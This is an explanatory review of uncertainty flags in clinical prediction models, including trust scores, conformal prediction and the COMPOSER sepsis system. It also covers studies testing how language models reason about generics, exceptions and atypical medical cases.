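The trust score instead measures how close a new case is to earlier ones. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for models that sort cases into classes, such as "will die" and "will survive". After removing outliers from the training data, one measures the distance from the new patient to the nearest remaining patient in each class. The trust score is the distance to the nearest class the model did not predict, divided by the distance to the class it predicted. If the model predicts survival, but the nearest survivor is 2 units away and the nearest patient who died is 1 unit away, the trust score is 0.5. This low score is a warning because the patient looks more like those who died.

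In tests with a small or moderate number of inputs, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the models' own confidence did, but it worked less well with very many inputs. Jiang and colleagues also note that the score is not guaranteed to find a model's mistakes. A low score suggests that the model's decision was unreasonable given the data, but even the best possible model would often be wrong about difficult cases.

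Because the trust score is a ratio, it can miss patients who are unlike anyone in the data. Someone 10 units from the nearest survivor and 20 from the nearest patient who died gets a trust score of 2, the same as someone at distances of 1 and 2.

Myers and colleagues compared the two methods on their heart patients. GRACE also underestimated risk in the 1% with the lowest trust scores, but it ranked them by risk about as well as it ranked everyone else, and its average error was about the same. The stroke model did better on the patients with the lowest trust scores than on the rest. These results favour the unreliability score, but its inventors ran the comparison and used data from a single registry. The trust score was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to check yes-or-no classifications, whereas GRACE predicts a probability.

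### Conformal prediction with 99 patients

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to give a range of outcomes that will be right with a chosen frequency. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the steps are:

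1. Build a prediction model on one group of patients.
2. Apply it to 99 other patients whose results are known, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take number 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 8 mmHg.
4. Add and subtract this error from each new prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of between 4 and 20.

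This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their error is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true result. This chance doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they contain the true result just as often.

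The 90% is an average over all groups of 99 patients that the researchers might have drawn. For any particular group, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. More calibration cases reduce this variation. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a simple bound showing that 1,000 cases are enough to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most about 14%.

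When the outcome is yes or no, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to deaths among intensive care patients with sepsis. The set could contain survival, death, both or neither, and only a set with one answer is a definite prediction. The researchers built the model at a Boston hospital and then tested it on a database covering many American hospitals, aiming for a 10% error rate each time. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

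| | Boston hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 4,187 | 10,362 |
| Flagged for a doctor to review | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Wrong predictions, as a share of all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Wrong predictions, as a share of definite predictions | 14.8% | 19.2% |

The overall error rate stayed close to 10% partly because a prediction set that contains both survival and death can never be wrong. At the other hospitals, almost one in five definite predictions was wrong, and this is the relevant error rate for a doctor who has just received a definite prediction. The rise in flagged patients is also useful because a hospital can notice it before it knows who died.

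Sets with several answers can also be confusing. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, a study of abnormal cervical cells, the sets reliably included the correct class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for one patient

Like calibration, coverage can be right on average but wrong for a whole group. In Barber and colleagues' example, a doctor's statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports a similar problem with conformal prediction applied to a GPT model's forecasts of death in intensive care. Overall coverage was above the 90% target, but coverage among survivors was too low.

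A guarantee of 90% coverage for each patient, given everything in their record, would be better, but Vovk proves that no method can usefully provide one without further assumptions. The proof applies when a patient's exact combination of features has essentially no chance of occurring twice, which is normal when a record contains many precise measurements. The data then cannot rule out that people with exactly these features respond quite differently from everyone else, and a method that guarantees 90% coverage whatever the truth must allow for this. For a numerical outcome, it must give an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome, it must include each answer at least 90% of the time, so it must give both answers at least 80% of the time.

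The usual solution is to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. With enough data, coverage can then come close to the target for each kind of patient. But a broken-leg case violates this assumption, because one small difference in the record changes the outcome completely.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of patients then get a range that misses the true value, and even if they all belong to one group with 10% of the population, the error rate in that group is 5%. This makes the ranges much wider, by about 43% if the errors follow a bell curve. They prove that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size.

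Researchers can guarantee coverage within groups in practice if they name the groups in advance. For separate groups, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, they can calibrate each group on its own cases. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for each group and give the patient the largest one that applies. This avoids having to choose between two reference classes for Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. Coverage would be right on average among smokers and among people with high cholesterol, but it would not be guaranteed for people in both groups unless the researchers had also named that combination as a group.

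*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility result in a new way, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) develops a method that controls a relaxed form of individual coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) surveys other methods, such as giving some calibration cases more weight than others. These methods have improved coverage for particular kinds of patients in practice, but Vovk's proof still applies to all of them.

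### How COMPOSER marks a patient "indeterminate"

COMPOSER is a sepsis model that uses conformal prediction for a different purpose. Before making a prediction, it checks whether the patient resembles those it learned from. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe the check, which runs every hour:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, blood tests and other data into 40 numbers, giving less weight to older measurements.
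2. COMPOSER compares these numbers with two reference sets from its training data. One comes from patients who were about to develop sepsis and the other from patients who were not.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER marks the patient "indeterminate" for that hour and makes no prediction. Otherwise it calculates a risk of sepsis.

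Suppose each reference set has 1,000 examples, and 30 in the sepsis set and 200 in the other are at least as unusual as the patient. The shares are then 3% and 20%, and the patient passes because of the 20%.

This check covers only the inputs, so passing it does not mean that the sepsis prediction has a 95% chance of being right. COMPOSER may also reject more than 5% of ordinary patients despite its 5% threshold, because the developers chose the reference examples partly for having little missing data and being easy to predict correctly, rather than at random.

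The developers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 hospital encounters at two American health systems, the University of California San Diego and Emory. The table shows how often COMPOSER declined to make a prediction.

| | Hours leading up to sepsis | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4–13.9% | 24.6–27.8% |
| Emergency departments | 6.5–9.9% | 13.6–16.1% |

Few patients with sepsis received no prediction at all. In the median cohort, COMPOSER rejected every hour leading up to sepsis for 1.1% of them.

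In intensive care at Emory, which had supplied no training data, COMPOSER had about 85% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network. This comparison does not isolate the effect of flagging unsuitable patients, because COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, so if both figures were based on the same alarm count, correct alarms must have fallen by about 84%. But COMPOSER still warned correctly in about 79% of the hours leading up to sepsis, so the two figures probably come from different ways of counting alarms. The 85% is therefore not a reliable guide to how much a hospital would benefit.

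### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the previous two years. Of the 6,217 patients with sepsis in the study, 1,152 were treated after the launch, and 9.5% of these died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for the season, how ill the patients were and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths.

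More than half of this estimated effect comes from the forecast. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points depend on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. All the emergency departments in the health system adopted COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group from the same months to check this. The fall was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other.

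COMPOSER could also have lowered the death rate by changing who counted as having sepsis. Like Epic's alert, its warnings might lead doctors to catch milder cases they would otherwise have missed and order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day after the launch. Winter infections could explain that rise, and patients were about equally ill on arrival in both periods, so this error is possible but not demonstrated.

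Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study cannot show that its "indeterminate" flag helped, because the hospital introduced the flag together with the risk score, a new alert for nurses, staff training and regular feedback. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. An alert without the flag might have had the same effect. To find out, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with or without the flag.

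It is also unclear what staff should do when a patient's result is indeterminate. COMPOSER's developers acknowledge this and suggest ordering more tests when the problem is missing data. In San Diego, nurses got an alert only when the risk score was above a threshold, so an indeterminate result apparently looked the same to them as a low-risk one.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) gave clinicians simulated patients with acute respiratory failure and an AI system's predictions about three possible causes. In one version, the researchers withheld potentially harmful predictions and told the clinicians that the system had abstained. This reduced the harm from bad predictions overall, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment that the patient needed. The researchers assumed that the harmful predictions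 could be identified, so a more accurate flag would not have prevented these missed treatments.

### What the inputs cannot show

These flags use only a patient's recorded data, so they cannot tell a man with familial hypercholesterolaemia from one without it if their entries are the same. Some newer methods also take gaps in the record into account. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which concerns Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, combines six warning signs, including disagreement between models, the amount of missing information, and how much the prediction changes under different assumptions about the missing values. These signs can reveal that a known test is missing, but not that the patient has a condition nobody thought to include.

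A flag based on inputs cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs, as happened when heart surgery became safer. A hospital with many unusual patients may also get many warnings even though the model's predictions for them are correct.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of methods that look for unfamiliar cases. Many of these methods measure either how uncertain a model is or how far a case lies from the training data. But a model can be uncertain about an ordinary case, and a rare case can come from the same population as the training data, so either measure can wrongly flag a case as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove these errors.

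Conformal prediction uses known outcomes for calibration, so local outcomes can update it. Without them, its coverage may fall well below the target in a new place. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods with a 95% coverage target reached at most about 85% in a new group of patients, even when the researchers corrected for a changed mix of cases. The transfer was more successful in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, where researchers recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new source and reached 90.2% coverage against a target of 90%.

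### Adding the doctors' notes

A doctor's notes may contain a decisive fact that has no field in a database. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of COMPOSER that uses a language model to find such facts. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system gives an alert as before. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, where many alerts are false, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms such as fever, chest pain or a history of drug use. A separate formula uses its findings to rank 19 possible diagnoses: severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system then gives an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

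The researchers tested the system on 754 emergency visits in 2024, without showing the alerts to staff. COMPOSER alone had a positive predictive value of 25.1%, and adding the language model raised it to 58.2%. Both versions caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. Dividing the work between the language model and the formula seems to have helped. On an earlier set of visits, the researchers asked the language model directly whether patients with uncertain scores had sepsis, and the system caught only 34.4% of cases.

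The scoring was lenient, so the improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first, so some false alerts may have gone uncounted. However, two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so a warning might have been useful for them.

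*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a language model that recommends epilepsy drugs using several versions of its instructions, saved from different rounds of learning. It defers to a human when the recommendations differ too much between versions.

The sepsis system can still miss facts in the notes, because the language model reads them only when COMPOSER's score is already uncertain. If a patient scores 0.2 because the database lacks a decisive fact, the notes go unread, even if a doctor has recorded that fact there.

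## How language models handle generalizations and exceptions

The language model in the sepsis system only has to find facts in a doctor's notes. A model that gives advice about a patient must also judge whether such a fact means a general rule doesn't apply to that patient. Researchers have tested this kind of judgment mostly with short puzzles about animals and invented objects, which require no medical knowledge.

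These tests involve three easily confused abilities. A model may know that "birds fly" has exceptions but fail to recognize one. It may also recognize exceptions when asked about them but describe a research finding as if the finding had none.

### Why it matters that Tweety is a penguin

"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement that tolerates exceptions and has no quantifier such as "all" or "most". The truth of a generic does not depend simply on how many cases fit it. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) count "ducks lay eggs" as true, although male ducks don't, and "Canadians are right-handed" as false, although most Canadians are.

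If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. This is defeasible reasoning, which draws conclusions that further information may overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". In a deductively valid argument, such as inferring that Tweety flies from "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", adding premises never removes the conclusion.

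If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we should drop the conclusion that Tweety flies, because a statement about a narrower class overrides one about the wider class that contains it. This is close to Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Learning that Tweety is white also puts Tweety in a narrower class, but we have no reason to think white birds fly less often than other birds, so the conclusion should stand.

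Sometimes the groups overlap and neither contains the other, as with Fred, who smokes and has high cholesterol. The standard example in logic is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. We can't conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist from the generalizations that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not.

### Twenty patterns and 28 models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on yes-or-no questions based on 20 patterns of defeasible reasoning. They wrote 20 questions for each pattern, plus matching questions with invented words, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean", so that a model could not answer them from memory. On the patterns with uncontroversial answers, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and an early version of GPT-4 93.5%. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

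A model can score high on these questions without knowing that generics have exceptions. To test for this knowledge, the researchers also asked whether some of the conclusions followed deductively. "Birds fly" does not deductively imply that Tweety flies, since Tweety could be an exception. On this simplest pattern, the 28 models accepted the ordinary inference 81% of the time on average, but correctly rejected the deductive one only 25% of the time. They accepted the deductive inference 75% of the time when the rule began with "all", which makes it valid, so on average they treated "birds fly" much like "all birds fly".

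Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most of the models either read generics as universal laws or failed to separate the two kinds of reasoning. Some may just have tended to answer "yes". The averages also include many weak models, so they are a poor guide to how the best ones perform. The models were evidently better at accepting a stated exception than at recognizing that a rule allows for exceptions. When a question stated that Tweety does not fly, they correctly declined 87% of the time to infer that Tweety flies.

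Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It fell for 14 and rose for 4, including two versions of GPT-4o. Three weaker models, two from the Llama 2 family and Yi, lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the average drop would be under 6 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found several kinds of error. In some answers, the model treated an exception as proof that the generic was false. In others, it required deductive certainty, or reasoned well and then contradicted itself at the end.

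All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models to future work, so their finding about step-by-step prompting does not cover models trained to reason at length before they answer.

### Judging whether a new fact matters

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tested whether models can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. It used a format from *Thinking like a skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues), in which a model reads a conclusion and then a new fact that may strengthen or weaken it. DEFREASING contains about 95,000 such questions, based on 8,726 generics about animals.

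In one example, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that Wumoxes, an invented animal, are cats, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then has to classify a new fact as making this conclusion more likely, making it less likely or doing neither. The table shows how often three of the twelve models answered each kind of question correctly.

| New fact | Correct answer | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4o |
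|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Koalas are not cats but sleep in trees | More likely | 94% | 26% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats but do not sleep in trees | Less likely | 94% | 51% | 99% |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | No impact | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2% | 50% | 94% |

Llama 3 treated almost every fact as relevant, while GPT-4o often answered "no impact" even when a fact supported the conclusion. Each model got some rows nearly perfect partly because it favoured certain answers. The highest overall F1 was about 0.64, where 1 is a perfect score and the three possible answers have equal weight. To save money, Allaway and McKeown ran the GPT models only on questions from 200 of the generics.

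The nearest equivalent of the penguin puzzle was much easier. When the Wumox was a cheetah, and cheetahs did not sleep in trees, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were both right more than 99% of the time, while the older Llama 2 was right 41% of the time. Even the correct answers may partly reflect a shortcut, because most models answered "less likely" more often when the new fact contained the word "not".

Some of the official answers are debatable. When people answered 390 of the questions, they agreed with the official answers 79% of the time. They often disagreed with one another about facts like the one about koalas, and about exceptions involving real animals. One such question was whether moose have teeth, given that moose that have lost their teeth do not. DEFREASING counts this as evidence against another kind of moose having teeth, but a person may reasonably see it as a special circumstance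 that is irrelevant to other moose. On the remaining kinds of question, people matched the official answers 96% of the time. The 0.64 therefore probably understates the ability of the twelve models, all of which are now out of date, but Llama 3's trouble with irrelevant facts and GPT-4o's trouble with the leopards look like real failures.

### Changing an answer when a new fact arrives

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a newer test that includes more recent models. Its program generates new puzzles about invented things, so no model can have seen them in training. In 900 conversations, the model received facts one at a time and, after each one, had to say whether a conclusion held by answering "yes", "no" or "unknown".

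Some puzzles used a chain of rules, such as that red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally wooden. Others used classes within classes, such as penguins within birds. The table includes only cases where a model had just answered "yes", and shows how often its next answer was correct when the new fact supported the conclusion and when it defeated it.

| Model | Chains, supporting fact | Chains, defeating fact | Classes, defeating fact |
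|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 88.1% | 87.3% | 90.8% |

Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, because most models handled facts that agreed with their last answer better than facts that contradicted it. In the chain puzzles, they also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but corrected its answer for only 20% of them. They suggest that models may recognize a defeating fact and still not revise their answers.

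The scoring probably makes some models seem to revise their answers less often than they do. DERELAB normally counts "no" as the right answer once a link in the chain breaks. But if a red object turns out not to be cubic, it could still be wooden, so "unknown" is a sensible answer. GPT-5-mini wrongly kept its opening answer in only 2% of the puzzles whose correct answer had changed by the end, so it can't have repeated "yes" very often, and many of its errors may have been "unknown". GPT-5.1 kept its opening answer in 43% of those puzzles, so a failure to revise better explains its errors.

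The class puzzles are a fairer test of this ability because the defeating fact directly rules out the property, which makes "no" clearly correct. GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of them correctly, but GPT-5.1 missed 29%.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a new fact before asking about the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B recognized only 26% of the defeating facts as weakening, down from 97%. The higher score had depended largely on answering the question about the conclusion first. The gap between supporting and defeating facts remained in all six models they retested this way and grew in five.

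Qwen3-32B's accuracy on defeating facts in the chain puzzles rose from 31% to 87% in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Step-by-step prompting had the opposite effect on most of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's models. Qwen3's training included this kind of reasoning, and DERELAB's puzzles are longer, so there is more to work out. But Qwen3-32B is the only model that Sadhu and colleagues tested both with and without thinking mode, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

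Recent models were good at ignoring irrelevant facts. In the easier puzzles with branching classes, a fact about one branch should not change the answer about another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrongly changed its answer after 36% of such facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these results may not describe current models.

### Summaries that make a finding too broad

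A model can also omit exceptions when it summarizes research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. It classed a conclusion as broad if it used a generic, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the patient group but omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

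The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, and how many of the models' summaries did. The last column is for prompts that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

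Asking for accuracy made most of the models' summaries broader, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of these models, drew broad conclusions in 40 summaries, twice the number of abstracts that did so.

Experts writing for other experts were more careful than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee also had models summarize 100 full medical articles that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, had already summarized. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in *Journal Watch*'s. Press officers and journalists might have done worse than the experts.

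The study measures wording, which is only a rough guide to whether a summary extends a finding beyond the people studied. Changing "was" to "is" in "surgery was associated with less cancer in adults with obesity" counts as broadening the claim, although it still covers the same people. But a summary that left out that all the patients were men could still count as restricted if it stayed in the past tense and made no recommendation.

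*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) later tested how models interpret such wording. It asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate how widely research conclusions applied, from only the people studied to everyone. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. So a scientist may write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with certain patients in mind, and a model may treat it as true of nearly everybody. The study did not repeat the test of summaries, which used models from March 2025 or earlier, so it does not show whether newer models write more careful summaries.

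A model can recognize exceptions well and still overgeneralize from limited findings. GPT-4o was right about 99% of the time when a DEFREASING question stated an exception, but the ChatGPT version of the model turned many limited findings, such as drug trial results, into broad ones.

### What short puzzles leave out

The penguin puzzle includes both the decisive fact and the rule that makes it decisive, but real cases rarely do. The 58-year-old man's record might mention, among dozens of entries, very high cholesterol and a father who had a heart attack at 45, with no note that these cast doubt on the 11% figure. A doctor or a model would have to pick them out and know that together they suggest familial hypercholesterolaemia.

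Puzzles also make irrelevant facts easy to identify, because a fact that no rule mentions usually doesn't matter. Suppose Tweety lives in New Zealand. This should not change the answer to a puzzle with no rule about New Zealand, but it would make a real bird slightly less likely to fly, since the country has several flightless species. A model can therefore score perfectly using only the stated rules and still lack the knowledge needed to spot a real exception. Invented animals stop a model from answering from memory, but they also stop the puzzle from testing that knowledge.

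Relevant facts are also far more common in these puzzles than in a medical record. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after about 1% of irrelevant facts. If it had the same error rate on a patient's record and judged each entry separately, it would flag about one false exception in a record with 100 irrelevant entries.

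## Language models given patients who break the usual pattern

Unlike the puzzles about Tweety and the Wumoxes, medical questions usually don't state the rule that makes a fact decisive, so the model has to supply it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar cues point to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient who has no brain takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain.

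The questions follow the format of American medical licensing exams and need only knowledge that doctors acquire early in their training. Each one changes a familiar kind of case in at least one of three ways:

- A decisive fact rules out the answer that the familiar cues suggest, as the missing brain does.
- The case suggests an obvious diagnosis or treatment but leaves out something a doctor would need to know first. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, and the test-taker has to decide whether to choose it.
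- A test result lies near a familiar cut-off, but the patient's circumstances make the cut-off inappropriate. To take an invented example, an oxygen level that would alarm a doctor in most patients may be normal for someone with long-standing lung disease.

Five doctors averaged 66% on the test. The best models, from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Some models made strange mistakes. GPT-4o answered that a patient without a brain might have a brain bleed because the EEG, a recording of brain activity, was abnormal. Asked about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 answered that special cuffs can take the reading on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist.

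The models were also overconfident. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that the answers could vary, and treated consistency as a sign of confidence. Even the best models were much more consistent than their accuracy justified. A doctor who checked an answer by asking again would often have received the same mistake.

The doctors' own score raises the question of whether the test is fair. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five doctors gave the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on these questions and the doctors scored 36%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would make a model answer inconsistently, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was nearly always right on nine of the 20 and nearly always wrong on eight. This argument is reasonable for ambiguous questions but not for errors in the answer key, because a model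 that always gave the sensible answer would be consistently marked wrong if the key were wrong. It is more reassuring that Kim and colleagues inspected the eight questions and found no systematic fault.

The models may also have been at a disadvantage. Their prompts began with worked examples from MMLU, a set of ordinary exam questions, which could have biased them toward the obvious answer. A doctor taking the whole test could notice that the obvious answer was often wrong.

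In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reran mARC-QA on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average score was 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. Many of the 61 models are small, so the average is a poor guide to the best ones, but the paper includes a heat map of each model's score. The gap between the two averages does show that a good score on ordinary exam questions does not guarantee a good score on mARC-QA.

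### When the right answer is missing

Another way to break a familiar pattern is to remove the right answer from an exam question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. The table shows how six models did on those 68 questions before and after the change.

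| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, since both versions of the questions require the same medical reasoning.

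The altered questions require slightly different reasoning, though. In an ordinary exam question, a model only has to find the best option. To choose "none of the other answers", it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, including a second-best option that some doctors might accept. This matters often, since 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

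Newer models do much better on a similar test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the right answer to each of 100 MedQA questions with an option that no other answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.8 still picked a wrong medical answer for 18% of the questions, GPT-5.5 for 12%, Grok 4.3 for 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 6%. The four models got 4% to 8% of the original questions wrong. With 300 changed questions, the models picked a wrong answer for 8% to 16%.

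Two features of Afrasyab's test affect these rates in opposite directions. Afrasyab told the models that the right answer might be missing, which made the test easier. But Afrasyab kept every altered question, whereas the clinician in Bedi and colleagues' study rejected about a third, so some answers marked wrong in Afrasyab's test may have been defensible.

The improvement also depends on the questions. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, Afrasyab's four models picked a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a format in which several questions share a pool of answers and some of the right answers are missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the models at declining to answer, but on a set of very hard medical questions with images, it still answered 54% of those whose right answer was missing. This would be expected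 if a model has to know the right answer to notice that it is missing, which is more likely on easy questions. When a question is hard, several wrong options may seem plausible.

Wrong options can also help a model find the right one. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 37.7% of questions right when the images that came with them were withheld. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%, which is what guessing among five options would produce. Real patients don't come with a list of options that includes the correct one, so scores on multiple-choice exams probably overstate how well a model would do without options.

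### How far a new fact should move a judgement

Most new facts about a patient are less decisive than a missing brain. They make a diagnosis somewhat more or less likely, or don't matter. Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess how well people weigh such facts. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how much it changes the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right. The rating is usually on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely", with "no effect" in the middle.

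There is often no single right answer, so the score depends on what a panel of experts chose. Suppose 10 of 15 experts say that a normal blood test makes a blood clot slightly less likely, 4 say it has no effect, and 1 says it makes a clot much less likely. Under the usual scoring method, "slightly less likely" earns 1 point, "no effect" earns 4/10 = 0.4, and "much less likely" earns only 1/10 = 0.1, even though it goes too far in the right direction.

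Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten sets. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early report on the project, compares the first four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The published version covers ten models. According to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models did about as well as medical students on several sets but worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

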